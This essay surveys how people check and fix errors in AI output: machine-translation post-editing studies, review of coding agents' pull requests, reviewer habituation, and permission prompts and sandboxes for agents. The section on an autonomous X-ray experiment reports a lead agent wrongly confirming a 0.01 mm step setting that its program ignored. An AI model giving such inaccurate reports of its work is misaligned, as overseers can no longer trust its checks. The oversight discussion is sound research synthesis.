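Suppose a queue holds 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong, and checking takes one minute per value under any arrangement. The numbers in this example are invented, but the error rates move in the same direction as in the experiment. When one person both checks and fixes, that person misses 40 wrong values and replaces 27 right ones with wrong ones, spending four minutes on each change. With separate fixers, the judges miss 30 wrong values and falsely flag 54 right ones. The fixers, who make no mistakes, need two minutes to find a real problem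 again and four to repair it, or four minutes to confirm that a flagged value is right.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Right values flagged or changed | Minutes of work after checking | Wrong values at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person judges and fixes | 40 | 27 | 348 | 67 |
| Separate fixers | 30 | 54 | 636 | 30 |
| Separate fixers, careless flags | 30 | 180 | 1,140 | 30 |
| Separate fixers, flags that show where the problem is | 30 | 54 | 409 | 30 |

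Splitting the work takes 288 more minutes and leaves 37 fewer wrong values, or about eight minutes for each wrong value avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong value would take up an hour later on. But only 10 of the 37 are avoided because the judges are more willing to flag errors. The other 27 are right values that a single reviewer would have changed to wrong ones and that the fixer leaves alone after a second look. An organisation could get much of that benefit by having a second person confirm each change, without splitting the jobs.

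Judges may also flag values carelessly when flagging takes only a click. If they flagged 20% of the right values instead of 6%, the time needed to avoid each wrong value would rise to about 21 minutes, and only 28% of flags would be justified. Fixers who see mostly false alarms might start dismissing flags after a glance. Like the original reviewer, they are tempted to do this because dismissing a flag is quick and repairing the value takes six minutes. If they wrongly dismissed 37 of the 70 real errors, as many wrong values would remain as when one person both found and fixed the errors.

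The fixer spends much of their time repeating what the judge has already done. In the last row of the table, the judge spends ten seconds marking the cell that contradicts the AI's value, which saves the fixer two minutes per flag. Splitting the work then takes only an hour more than having one person do both jobs. This assumes that the extra ten seconds don't discourage anyone from flagging. Having to mark a cell would also make it harder to flag a value without looking at the cell's table, so it might reduce careless flags.

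Splitting finding and fixing between two people makes the least sense when finding an error also reveals the correction. A reviewer who sees 533 in the report and 553 in the table can correct the number in a few seconds, while a separate fixer would have to open the report and repeat the comparison. Splitting makes more sense when fixing the error takes much longer than finding it, or requires a skill the reviewer lacks.

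### A scientist who leaves the repairs to AI agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents to map how tiny crystals are arranged in a film, using a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next place to measure and plotted the results. The team kept every message over three sessions and more than 50 hours, and the researchers used AI models to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

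The scientist caught errors regularly but made only one fix in all three sessions, to the software that connected the agents to the instrument. In the first and third sessions, 18% of all corrections began with the scientist noticing someone else's error, about the same share as for the lead agent. In the second session, the scientist's share was 8%. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least one participant besides the finder. And 32–41% needed only a clarification, for example when an agent had misread a result, so pointing out the mistake was enough to correct it.

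In one case, the scientist had allowed measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, but saw on a plot that they still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. To spot this, the scientist had to look at the plot and have an idea of what it should show. The agent responsible for the program that chose the positions then changed it. The scientist could report the fault in ordinary language without reading the code. When a decision by the scientist led to a change in the code, the agents typically made the first edit within three or four minutes.

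An arrangement like this removes most of the repair work a person has to do, but the study can't show whether it helped the scientist catch more errors, because the scientist never had to make the repairs in any session. The records also contain only errors that somebody noticed, and they come from one scientist at one instrument. The tracing is imperfect too, since a human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed sequences agreed with 62–86% of them.

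The scientist also had to keep checking after an agent had reported no problems. The lead agent had confirmed that the minimum step was 0.01 mm before the plot showed the 0.05 mm grid. The minimum step was set to 0.01 mm, but the program ignored the setting.

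## Editing machine translations

Translators who correct machine drafts are usually responsible for both finding and fixing the errors. Researchers have recorded this work keystroke by keystroke, and a few have also counted the errors left in the finished text. The amount of editing doesn't always match the quality of the result, because an editor who changes little may have had a good draft or may have missed its errors.

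### Keeping, editing or retranslating

A post-editor sees the original text beside the machine's version, usually a sentence at a time. How much they change depends on what the client wants. Light post-editing aims for a text that is accurate and understandable, even if clumsy, while full post-editing aims for one that reads as if someone had written it in the target language. *LangMark* (2025) contains about 207,000 machine-translated sentences and phrases with corrections by professional editors, who were instructed to do full post-editing. They had to get the meaning, grammar, tone and the client's preferred terms right while reusing as much of the machine's wording as possible. Many drafts were grammatical but wrong for the context, such as one that translated "pitch" in a business text as tar.

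For each sentence, the editor can keep the draft, edit it, or delete it and translate the original from scratch. LangMark's editors had to decide quickly which parts of a draft they could use. Speed matters because the time spent checking a draft is lost if the editor then deletes it. Suppose a sentence takes 60 seconds to translate from scratch and 15 seconds to compare with its draft. If repairs take another 30 seconds, the draft saves 15 seconds. If repairs would take 70 seconds, starting again is faster, but the sentence then takes 75 seconds in total, 15 more than it would have taken without a draft.

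Studies disagree about how much time machine drafts save translators. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) compared how quickly 18 professionals translated English texts into six languages with and without drafts. Correcting Google Translate's drafts was faster than translating from scratch in every language, by 32% (Vietnamese) to 119% (Dutch). *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) found no clear saving from English into Czech. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds a word, while correcting drafts took 4.1 to 8.3 seconds, depending on the system. Both studies used systems now several years old.

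### What an edit rate measures

The usual measure of how much an editor changed a draft is the human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the draft into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the edited text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase. The rate is "human-targeted" because it compares the draft with an editor's correction of that draft, whereas other measures use an independent translation.

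Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give an example that shows the main weakness of edit rate. The original sentence warns people against a product, but the draft reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" The editor only has to insert "not", which is one edit in a nine-word sentence, a rate of 11%. Another draft, about a battery, is garbled but understandable, and needs at least five edits to become a 14-word sentence, a rate of 36% or more. The battery draft's edit rate is over three times as high, but only the product draft would mislead a customer. If the editor overlooks the missing "not", the rate is zero, the same as for a perfect draft.

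The edit rate measures effort fairly well. Scarton and colleagues had five translators correct the same 1,047 Spanish drafts, and the rate had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the time spent per word (1 would mean that the two measures ranked the drafts identically). But on these same drafts, the translators' average edit rates ranged from 25% to 32%, and their average times from 2.4 to 4.2 seconds a word. A low rate can therefore come from a good draft, a tired or hurried editor, or an instruction to edit lightly. To find out which, someone has to check the edited translation for remaining errors.

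In a study by Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, twenty people corrected French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Sixteen were specialists in the field, and the other four were translators, linguists or translation students. Of the 337 texts they returned, 13 had no changes. The translators had an average edit rate of 8%, and the specialists' rate was more than ten percentage points higher, although the groups were both told to make the text fit for a French journal. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators were following the professional rule of making only necessary changes, or that they lacked the knowledge to see some of the errors.

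For the 24 texts that both groups had edited, annotators recorded what happened to each error in the draft. They also recorded each change to wording that was already correct.

| Result of editing | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right wording changed harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Right wording made wrong | 33 | 26 |

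The translators left 37% of the errors untouched, while the specialists left 19%, so restraint can't fully explain the translators' low edit rate. The specialists also made more needless changes. A quarter of these introduced an error, compared with about a third of the translators'. The specialists introduced 33 of the 131 errors in their finished texts.

The comparison doesn't show that translators are careless, because Minder and colleagues had encouraged the specialists to edit translations of their own papers. The specialists knew what the text was supposed to mean and presumably cared more than a hired editor would about an error in it. The comparison can't separate the effect of their greater knowledge from that of their greater stake. One group also had only four people, so a single weak editor could change its results a lot. One translator's edit of one text contained all the errors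 that the annotators rated critical.

Drafts from the translation service DeepL scored highest before editing, but after editing they averaged 85 out of 100, against 90 for those from its competitor Systran. This may be due to chance, since there were only 24 texts across three systems, but Lijo's formula would predict it if editors check good drafts less.

Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for counting errors. One widely used score rose by less than a point after editing in both groups, while the annotators' score rose by 26 points for the specialists and 16 for the translators. DivEMT had already found that such scores were a poor guide to effort. Google's Vietnamese drafts had the highest score for overlap with a human translation and its Dutch drafts the lowest, yet the Dutch editors gained far more speed. The Dutch editors also left about a quarter of the sentences unchanged,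 compared with about 3% for the Vietnamese editors. Overlap scores aren't really comparable between languages, which explains part of the mismatch, and within each language the system with the higher scores saved more time. DivEMT did not assess the finished translations, so some of the unchanged sentences may have been wrong.

### Errors that survive editing

In a translation company, a second person often reviews the edited text. Zouhar and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in 2021 with 15 post-editors and 17 reviewers, all professionals. They mixed some raw output from one of the translation systems in with the edited texts. The reviewers knew they might receive unedited machine translation, and had instructions to fix only true errors, not matters of taste.

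The reviewers changed the raw output very little. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their final version scored 0.92 against the raw draft, close to the 0.93 average for texts that an editor had already corrected. In the first stage, post-editors' versions of the same system's drafts had scored 0.80. Aleš Tamchyna, one of the researchers, suspected that the reviewers "expected the translations to already be correct", according to *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, an article from the trade news outlet Slator.

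However, the reviewers did notice that the raw output was worse. They also had to mark errors and rate their severity, and they gave the raw output an average of 0.83 per sentence, compared with 0.51 across all the texts and 0.28 for the same system's drafts after editing. Perhaps the serious errors needed only small repairs, like the missing "not", or perhaps the reviewers marked some errors without fixing them properly. Nobody assessed the texts after the review, so the study doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

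In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) counted errors in translations before and after editing by people and by an AI model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For English–German, human editors changed 68% of the passages in the best machine translation and 35% of those in a human translation, although the human translation contained more serious errors. The researchers suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar. By contrast, the Greek teachers corrected an AI's harsh scores slightly less than a colleague's.

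| English–German draft | Change in major errors after human editing | Change after AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | −2.7% | −27.8% |
| Best machine translation | −4.3% | +8.5% |
| Average machine translation | −41.3% | −37.0% |

Human editing improved the best machine translation, raising the share of passages with no errors from 34% to 46%, but most of the improvement was in minor errors. The average machine translation started with more than twice as many major errors as the best one, and many were probably easy to spot. The few major errors in a good draft are likely to be hard to see.

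Fluency is one possible reason. Neural systems, which replaced statistical ones during the 2010s, produce smoother sentences, so editors can no longer rely on awkward phrasing as a warning of errors. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2017 suggestion that this makes post-editing more demanding and more prone to error, and a finding from the same year that neural systems may sacrifice accuracy for fluency on subjects outside their training. Hidden errors are therefore plausible, but Zouhar and colleagues used only neural drafts in their experiment, so it could not test whether editors miss more errors in neural drafts than in statistical ones.

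Since then, translation companies have started using language models to edit drafts before a person sees them. For *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) had 60 professional translators assess translations into ten languages without knowing which system produced them. Google Translate's output had about 23% fewer errors, and about 32% fewer major or critical errors, after a language model edited it. The language model had an advantage because it could consult the client's style rules and earlier translations, and both researchers work for the company that offers the system. In one set-up, passages adapted from similar sentences in a store of old translations made up 19% of the material but contained 33% of the severe errors. The language model may have preserved mistakes in these drafts or made them worse.

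AI editors can also change too much. LangMark tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, without giving it earlier corrections to imitate. Its edits moved the Italian drafts further from the professionals' versions, raising the edit rate from 15% to 21%. This is partly because the professionals had started from the same drafts and kept as much of them as they could, so any rewording, even a good one, counted against the model.

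### Highlighting likely errors for editors

One way to make the remaining errors easier to find is to highlight the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half into Italian and half into Dutch. The others prepared one set of highlights or judged the results. The researchers split the editors in each language into four groups of three, spreading fast and slow editors evenly across the groups. One group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed, the third on words marked by a model trained on human error ratings, and the fourth on words for which the translation system's own predictions were unstable.

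No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Two-thirds of the editors who had used highlights were slower with them than without them on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster with them on the social media posts. QE4PE attributes the difference to the time editors spend checking terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can fix a highlighted slip of style quickly.

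Italian editors changed more of the text with highlights (12–16%) than without them (5%), while Dutch editors changed less with highlights (9–11%) than without them (14%). The researchers suspect a cultural difference, but with three editors in each group, personal habits could account for much of it.

Overall quality ratings hardly differed between the groups. In a sample of the texts, professional editors without highlights reduced the number of errors from 150 to 98 in Italian and from 134 to 101 in Dutch, so more than half the original number remained. Major errors fell by a larger proportion, from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch.

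Highlights had a clearer effect on the correction of 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a missing negation or a wrong acronym. Editors without highlights fixed 44% of these errors, while those with highlights fixed 60–63%. All six editors without highlights removed a planted addition, but only one corrected two swapped numbers, and none fixed any of the three wrong acronyms in one document. Swapped numbers and wrong acronyms leave the sentence sounding natural, so an editor can find them only by comparing the translation with the original. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most swapped digits, but they had one number to check at a time, whereas the QE4PE editors had almost 9,000 words.

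The highlights from the translation system's own predictions covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet the editors who saw them fixed only 60%. False alarms are a likely reason, since these editors changed only 20–25% of the highlighted text. Some editors said they had stopped paying attention to the highlights. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest they had. Earlier studies of highlighted code also found that too much highlighting can overload people.

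The model trained on error ratings missed three of the planted errors in both languages. Editors who saw its highlights fixed 36% of these, and editors without any highlights fixed 39%. These rates don't suggest that highlights lead editors to neglect unhighlighted text, which is a common worry, but three errors and six editors per group are too few to rule it out.

### Paying by the word, the edit or the hour

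Most translation companies still charge by the word. *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?*, a forum post (Stroman, 2025), quotes a 2024 industry survey in which 87% did. An editor paid by the word earns the same whether or not they miss an error, so any extra checking is unpaid. If an editor receives €50 for a 1,000-word text, they earn €25 an hour by finishing in two hours, but less than €17 an hour if they spend a third hour on careful comparison.

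When editors are paid by the word, a missed error affects them mainly if someone notices it. Welocalize, a translation company that helped create LangMark, regularly assesses its linguists' work and may retrain or reassign them as a result. Such checks give editors a reason to care about errors that the client might never discover.

Some clients pay less per word when they expect a draft to need few edits. If the lower rate brings the pay for the same text down to €20, an editor who spends three hours on it instead of two earns less than €7 an hour instead of €10. A missed error does as much harm as before, but the editor has less to lose by forfeiting the job and isn't paid for correcting errors beyond the estimate. DivEMT's results suggest that such estimates will often be wrong if they are based on automatic quality scores.

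Paying editors for the edits they make creates the opposite problem. *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from the language industry trade association GALA, argues that this gives editors a reason to change wording that was good enough. It would also pay them only the price of a single edit for inserting the missing "not", and nothing for confirming that a sentence is right. GALA gives no measurements of how editors respond.

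Payment by time covers checking as well as typing, but someone has to decide whether pauses and research count, and GALA notes that tracking can be intrusive. Under its *fair rate policy*, the translation company Translated bases its rates on the average time professionals need to check and correct each word. A careful editor could still lose out, because if many others skimp on checking, the average time falls and the rate presumably falls with it.

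None of the editing experiments above compared ways of paying people. DivEMT paid for every word at the rate for new translation, and Zouhar and colleagues' participants received their usual professional wages. Liu, Riley and colleagues assume that post-editing normally costs about 60% as much as translation. Editors paid reduced rates might check less than DivEMT's participants did.

### Checking with and without an original

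Much of this should apply to other kinds of review, where deciding whether to change anything also takes time. *Time Is Effort* studied editors correcting English grammar and found that this decision was among the biggest influences on how long a sentence took to edit. Tools that make corrections quicker to type don't reduce the time spent deciding.

Translators can check each sentence against the original, an advantage that many reviewers lack. Zouhar and colleagues cite two studies, from 2013 and 2015, in which people who edited translations without seeing the original produced worse results than those who could see it. If a translation reads "Do buy this product," which is odd but grammatical, an editor with the original can see that "not" is missing and fix the error by adding that one word.

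The original doesn't help much if the editor lacks the knowledge to interpret it, as may have happened to Minder and colleagues' translators with technical terms. It also has to be short enough to compare with the AI's output. Checking that an AI's one-page summary of a 200-page report leaves out nothing important could mean reading all 200 pages.

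## Reviewing AI-written code and approving what coding agents do

A programmer who reviews AI-written code often has only a short description of what the code should do, whereas a translator can compare a draft with the original. The code can read well, pass its automated tests and still fail in a situation that nobody tested. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write, test and submit code largely on their own. An agent's user oversees it as it works by answering its requests for permission to run commands or change files, and someone can review the result before it becomes part of the project.

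### Five ways to answer a pull request

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. It shows every line that the change adds or removes, usually with a description and the results of automated tests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the shared code. If an agent wrote the code, a person, the contributor, usually gave it the task but may not have read the result.

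| Decision | Who pays now | Who pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Merge as it is | Nobody, beyond any checking | Users and maintainers, if an error escapes |
| Edit by hand | The reviewer, who makes the repair | Users and maintainers, if the repair is wrong |
| Ask the agent to revise | The reviewer, who writes the request and reads the new version, and whoever pays for the agent | The reviewer, if it takes more rounds |
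| Reject | The reviewer, who may have to explain, and the contributor, who loses the work | Anyone who still needs the change |
| Merge now and fix later | Nobody, beyond any checking | Users until the fix arrives, and whoever makes it |

Asking an agent to revise its code can take longer than repairing the code by hand, even though the request is short. Suppose a reviewer finds a fault that would take 20 minutes to repair by hand. Writing the request takes two minutes, and reading the new version takes ten because the agent may have changed other lines too. The reviewer saves eight minutes if the first revision is right, but spends four minutes more than on a manual repair if a second is needed.

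Rejecting code may be less awkward when a machine wrote it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. One respondent wrote that reviewing people's code takes empathy, whereas "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt." Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how they communicate, 28% described a more direct tone or less mentoring. This would make correcting the code less socially difficult, although the contributor who submitted it may still take offence.

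### How much review agents' pull requests get

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). They found no recorded review for 20,621 (61%). AI systems alone reviewed another 7,625, so 84% had no recorded review by a person. However, a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed.

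Both people and AI systems took part in reviewing 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, or 31.09%. The paper's table gives this percentage, but its text mistakenly gives 40.34%, which would make the shares for the three kinds of review add up to 109%.

The 61% is also weak evidence of how people treat AI-written code in particular, because there is no matching figure for human-written code. Duma and colleagues made that comparison in a smaller set of projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

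| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI systems only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI systems | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, and the rate was similar for those written by agents and those written by people. In the remaining projects, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The high overall figure therefore comes mostly from the remaining projects, which may review few pull requests, whoever writes them.

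When an agent had written the code, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% when a person had written it. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. The category for ordinary human review also doesn't indicate how carefully people read the code, since it includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

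The share of unreviewed work may also have fallen since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and looked only at merged pull requests. The share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for people's. But in 40% of cases the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had set it the task, while 22% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less. The developer knows what the code is for, which makes checking easier, but also wants the task finished.

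Maintainers often merge an agent's code exactly as submitted. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Maintainers merged 84% of the agent's pull requests and 91% of the others. Among those merged, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. The size of revisions did not differ clearly between the two groups. Nearly half of the agent's revised pull requests needed a bug fix.

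These similar rates are mildly reassuring, but as with edited translations, a lack of changes doesn't prove the work was right. Developers may also have corrected the agent's code before submitting it, which would make the agent's work look better than it was. The agent's pull requests may also have taken longer to check, since 40% of a sample of its merged pull requests had several purposes, such as adding a feature and restructuring old code, compared with 12% of the others.

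Some evidence suggests that AI-written code takes more rounds of review than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Extra rounds add to the work of correcting the code, but they also show that someone objected to something.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

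*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they asked for changes less often. They put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines, although their reviews took several times longer to arrive. The typical pull request had not become smaller, and approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The paper attributes the rise in approvals to reviewers approving by reflex as their workload grew.

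A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, though only about 65% of reviewers followed this pattern. It did not find that comments became more perfunctory. The calendar date made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for experience, which counts against the explanation that approvals rose because agents were improving month by month.

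Reviewers may have good reasons to approve more. They may have learned which tasks an agent handles well and given it more of those, or learned to write better instructions. Lijo's formula also predicts that a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong will check less, which is sensible if errors are rare. Neither study measured errors in the approved code, so their results could reflect either well-founded confidence or carelessness.

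Agarwal and colleagues think this pattern conflicts with their finding that humans now review more of agents' work. Both could be true if projects send more pull requests to reviewers while each reviewer approves more readily. A manager who tracked only the share of pull requests reviewed would then think oversight was improving even as each review became less demanding.

### Errors found after the merge

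Fixes made after a merge are a closer, though incomplete, measure of what reviewers missed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one within 30 days. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and an AI model labelled the rest. One of those two researchers checked the model's work and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

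Of 2,012 merged pull requests by agents, 3.7% needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 by people in the same period. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents' work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The method misses slow fixes and faults that nobody noticed, so the true number of escaped errors is probably higher, and a careless project could look good by this measure.

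Catching these errors by reading more carefully would take a lot of time. If an extra 20 minutes on every merged agent pull request had caught all the errors behind that 3.7%, reviewers would have spent about nine hours per error. That is worthwhile for an error that exposes customers' data, but not for a broken link on a help page. The time per error would be lower if more errors had escaped review.

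Knowing which changes deserve the extra time would help reviewers. When two pull requests by agents in the same project were similar in size, one with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) as the other had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Pull requests with more review comments also had higher odds, probably because difficult changes attracted more comments and still had errors left in them.

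The agent that wrote the faulty code also opened 70% of the 263 fixes, while people opened 27%. Merging now and fixing later is less work for maintainers than it used to be, because an agent often does the repair. But these records don't show who noticed the fault, and a user may have lost an afternoon to it before anyone asked the agent for a fix. In half of the cases, the fault stayed in the project for more than a week.

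### What changes when reviewers think AI wrote the code

Repository records can't separate the effect of AI authorship from differences in the code itself, so researchers give people the same code with different labels. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but in two of the files a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

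Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about five seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage with nested conditions and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short passages. Khojah and colleagues take short eye jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, but the label didn't change the length of participants' jumps. They conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

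Jump length is an indirect measure of care, and rereading a difficult line may be useful however the eyes move. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time on the prompt, which 14 of them used in their review. Several went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. The prompt thus gave them something to check the output against, partly as the original text does for a translator, although code can match its prompt and still be wrong.

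The researchers had planted faults in all four files but did not check whether participants found them. The experiment therefore measures attention and cannot show whether the extra seconds helped participants catch any bugs. The interviews suggest one reason a label might matter. A game developer said that there was probably a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but that the same code from an AI would immediately look suspicious.

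*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) measured which patches reviewers preferred. The experiment involved 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and the analysis covered 93 valid responses, including those of all 14 professionals. Participants had up to 75 minutes to examine four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. For each vulnerability, they saw two patches, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Participants could keep or switch their choice, and had to explain their decision either way.

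Participants switched in 17% of cases when the patch they had chosen was labeled as written by an AI, and in 6% when it was labeled as written by a person. The whole difference came from the students. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but that is too few cases to show that the label doesn't affect them. Even the students usually didn't switch, and more than 70% of all explanations didn't mention who had written the patch.

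Every patch had passed its tests and a manual check by the researchers, yet some students distrusted the AI-written ones. In a review, this distrust could lead to overcorrection. Because the experiment included no faulty patches, it didn't test whether the same distrust would help anyone catch one.

One experiment does measure whether people accept wrong code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues studied small revisions that a developer can accept or reject with a single action. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the 385 developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect. Since rejecting was as easy as accepting, the likely reason is that complex code is harder to check, as the larger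 mazes were in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments.

By contrast, a small laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, found that 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better, when they knew that an AI had written the code they were repairing. These students were already working on the code, so a label may have been more useful to them than to someone deciding whether to accept a finished revision.

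Practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which also draws on answers from 239 practitioners, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Over half said they would want to reason through the critical cases themselves before approving AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code. These are self-reports and may not match what people do. Khojah and colleagues' participants also described themselves as more thorough, but the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* became more willing to approve agents' work.

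Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to correct emissions figures, but none of these experiments did the same for code. The best evidence on code is therefore about the effort of checking it. No one has tested whether programmers let known bugs through because sending the code back would take another round of review.

### Who should bear the cost of review

An agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer may need an hour to decide whether to trust it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of practitioners said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. A quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. The survey explains why many want contributors to do more of the work, but it can't show how much time maintainers lost, and people with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer.

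The argument for having contributors check AI-written code first is that they know what they asked for. They can run the code, describe what they tested and split a large change into smaller ones before a maintainer, who would first have to work out the purpose of the change, reads it. When Rahman and colleagues asked what makes people postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 65% chose a vague description, and about half chose missing tests or a very large change. Even when automated tests passed, practitioners were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation. For restructuring that supposedly left a program's behaviour unchanged, 52% would accept human-written code and 20% would accept AI-written code. The researchers acknowledge that the wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the gap.

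Some projects have turned these demands into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

Under such rules, newcomers with a correct fix must do the same extra work as people who submit code they haven't read, and some will give up. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. That may reflect worse submissions, stricter maintainers or both. An AI can also write a convincing description and a set of tests, so the evidence that maintainers ask for may no longer prove that a person has checked anything. Respondents put more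 trust in signs that are harder to produce without understanding the code, such as a contributor's answers to questions and willingness to maintain the change.

There is still a case for leaving much of the checking to maintainers. They know the project's history, have to maintain the code, and learn how it is changing by reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners worry about losing this understanding when people stop reviewing. If contributors did all the checking, those who never return would have less reason to do it well, because they have little stake in errors that appear months later.

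Tool makers so far bear little of the formal responsibility. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found that the terms of service for coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues propose judging agents partly by how much checking they require of reviewers. That would give companies a reason to produce smaller changes and to separate the agent's claims from what a person has confirmed. Although agents already make most of the repairs to their own merged code, as tool makers could point out, the extra faults in agents' work still burden users and whoever notices them. Other practitioners want AI systems to take over the reviewing, which would shift some of the burden of checking to whoever pays for those systems.

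### Why people stop reading permission prompts

People review a pull request after the agent has finished its work, but they answer a permission prompt before the agent acts. The agent pauses, shows the command it is about to run or the file it is about to change, and waits for the user to allow or refuse the action. Many tools also let the user allow all similar actions from then on.

Allowing an action usually takes one key press. Refusing it stops the work, and the user may then have to explain what the agent should do instead. Reading the prompt carefully also takes time, and may not help if the prompt shows a long command without showing what it will affect. Checking frequent prompts of this kind takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to find anything, and under Lijo's formula a person should stop looking in these conditions.

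Suppose one request in 500 would do harm and reading a request takes ten seconds. Someone who reads every request spends about 83 minutes for each harmful one. If the prompts are so uninformative that the reader recognises only a quarter of the harmful requests, catching each one takes more than five and a half hours. A user who has approved several hundred harmless requests in a row has learned that reading them makes no difference. Some translators in the QE4PE experiment came to ignore highlights in the same way.

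If the tool stopped asking about the 450 of the 500 requests that could do no harm, the user would spend about eight minutes reading per harmful request, or 33 minutes with the uninformative prompts. Prompts that let the user recognise every harmful request would cut the 33 minutes to eight.

One way to remove harmless requests is a sandbox, which restricts the agent to certain files and network addresses. The agent can work inside it without asking, because a mistake can't spread beyond those limits. The user makes one decision about the limits instead of hundreds about single commands, and has more reason to think about it carefully. But if the limits are too wide, the sandbox removes prompts that the user should have seen. Permission to repeat an action without asking has the same weakness, especially if the user grants it just to stop the prompts.

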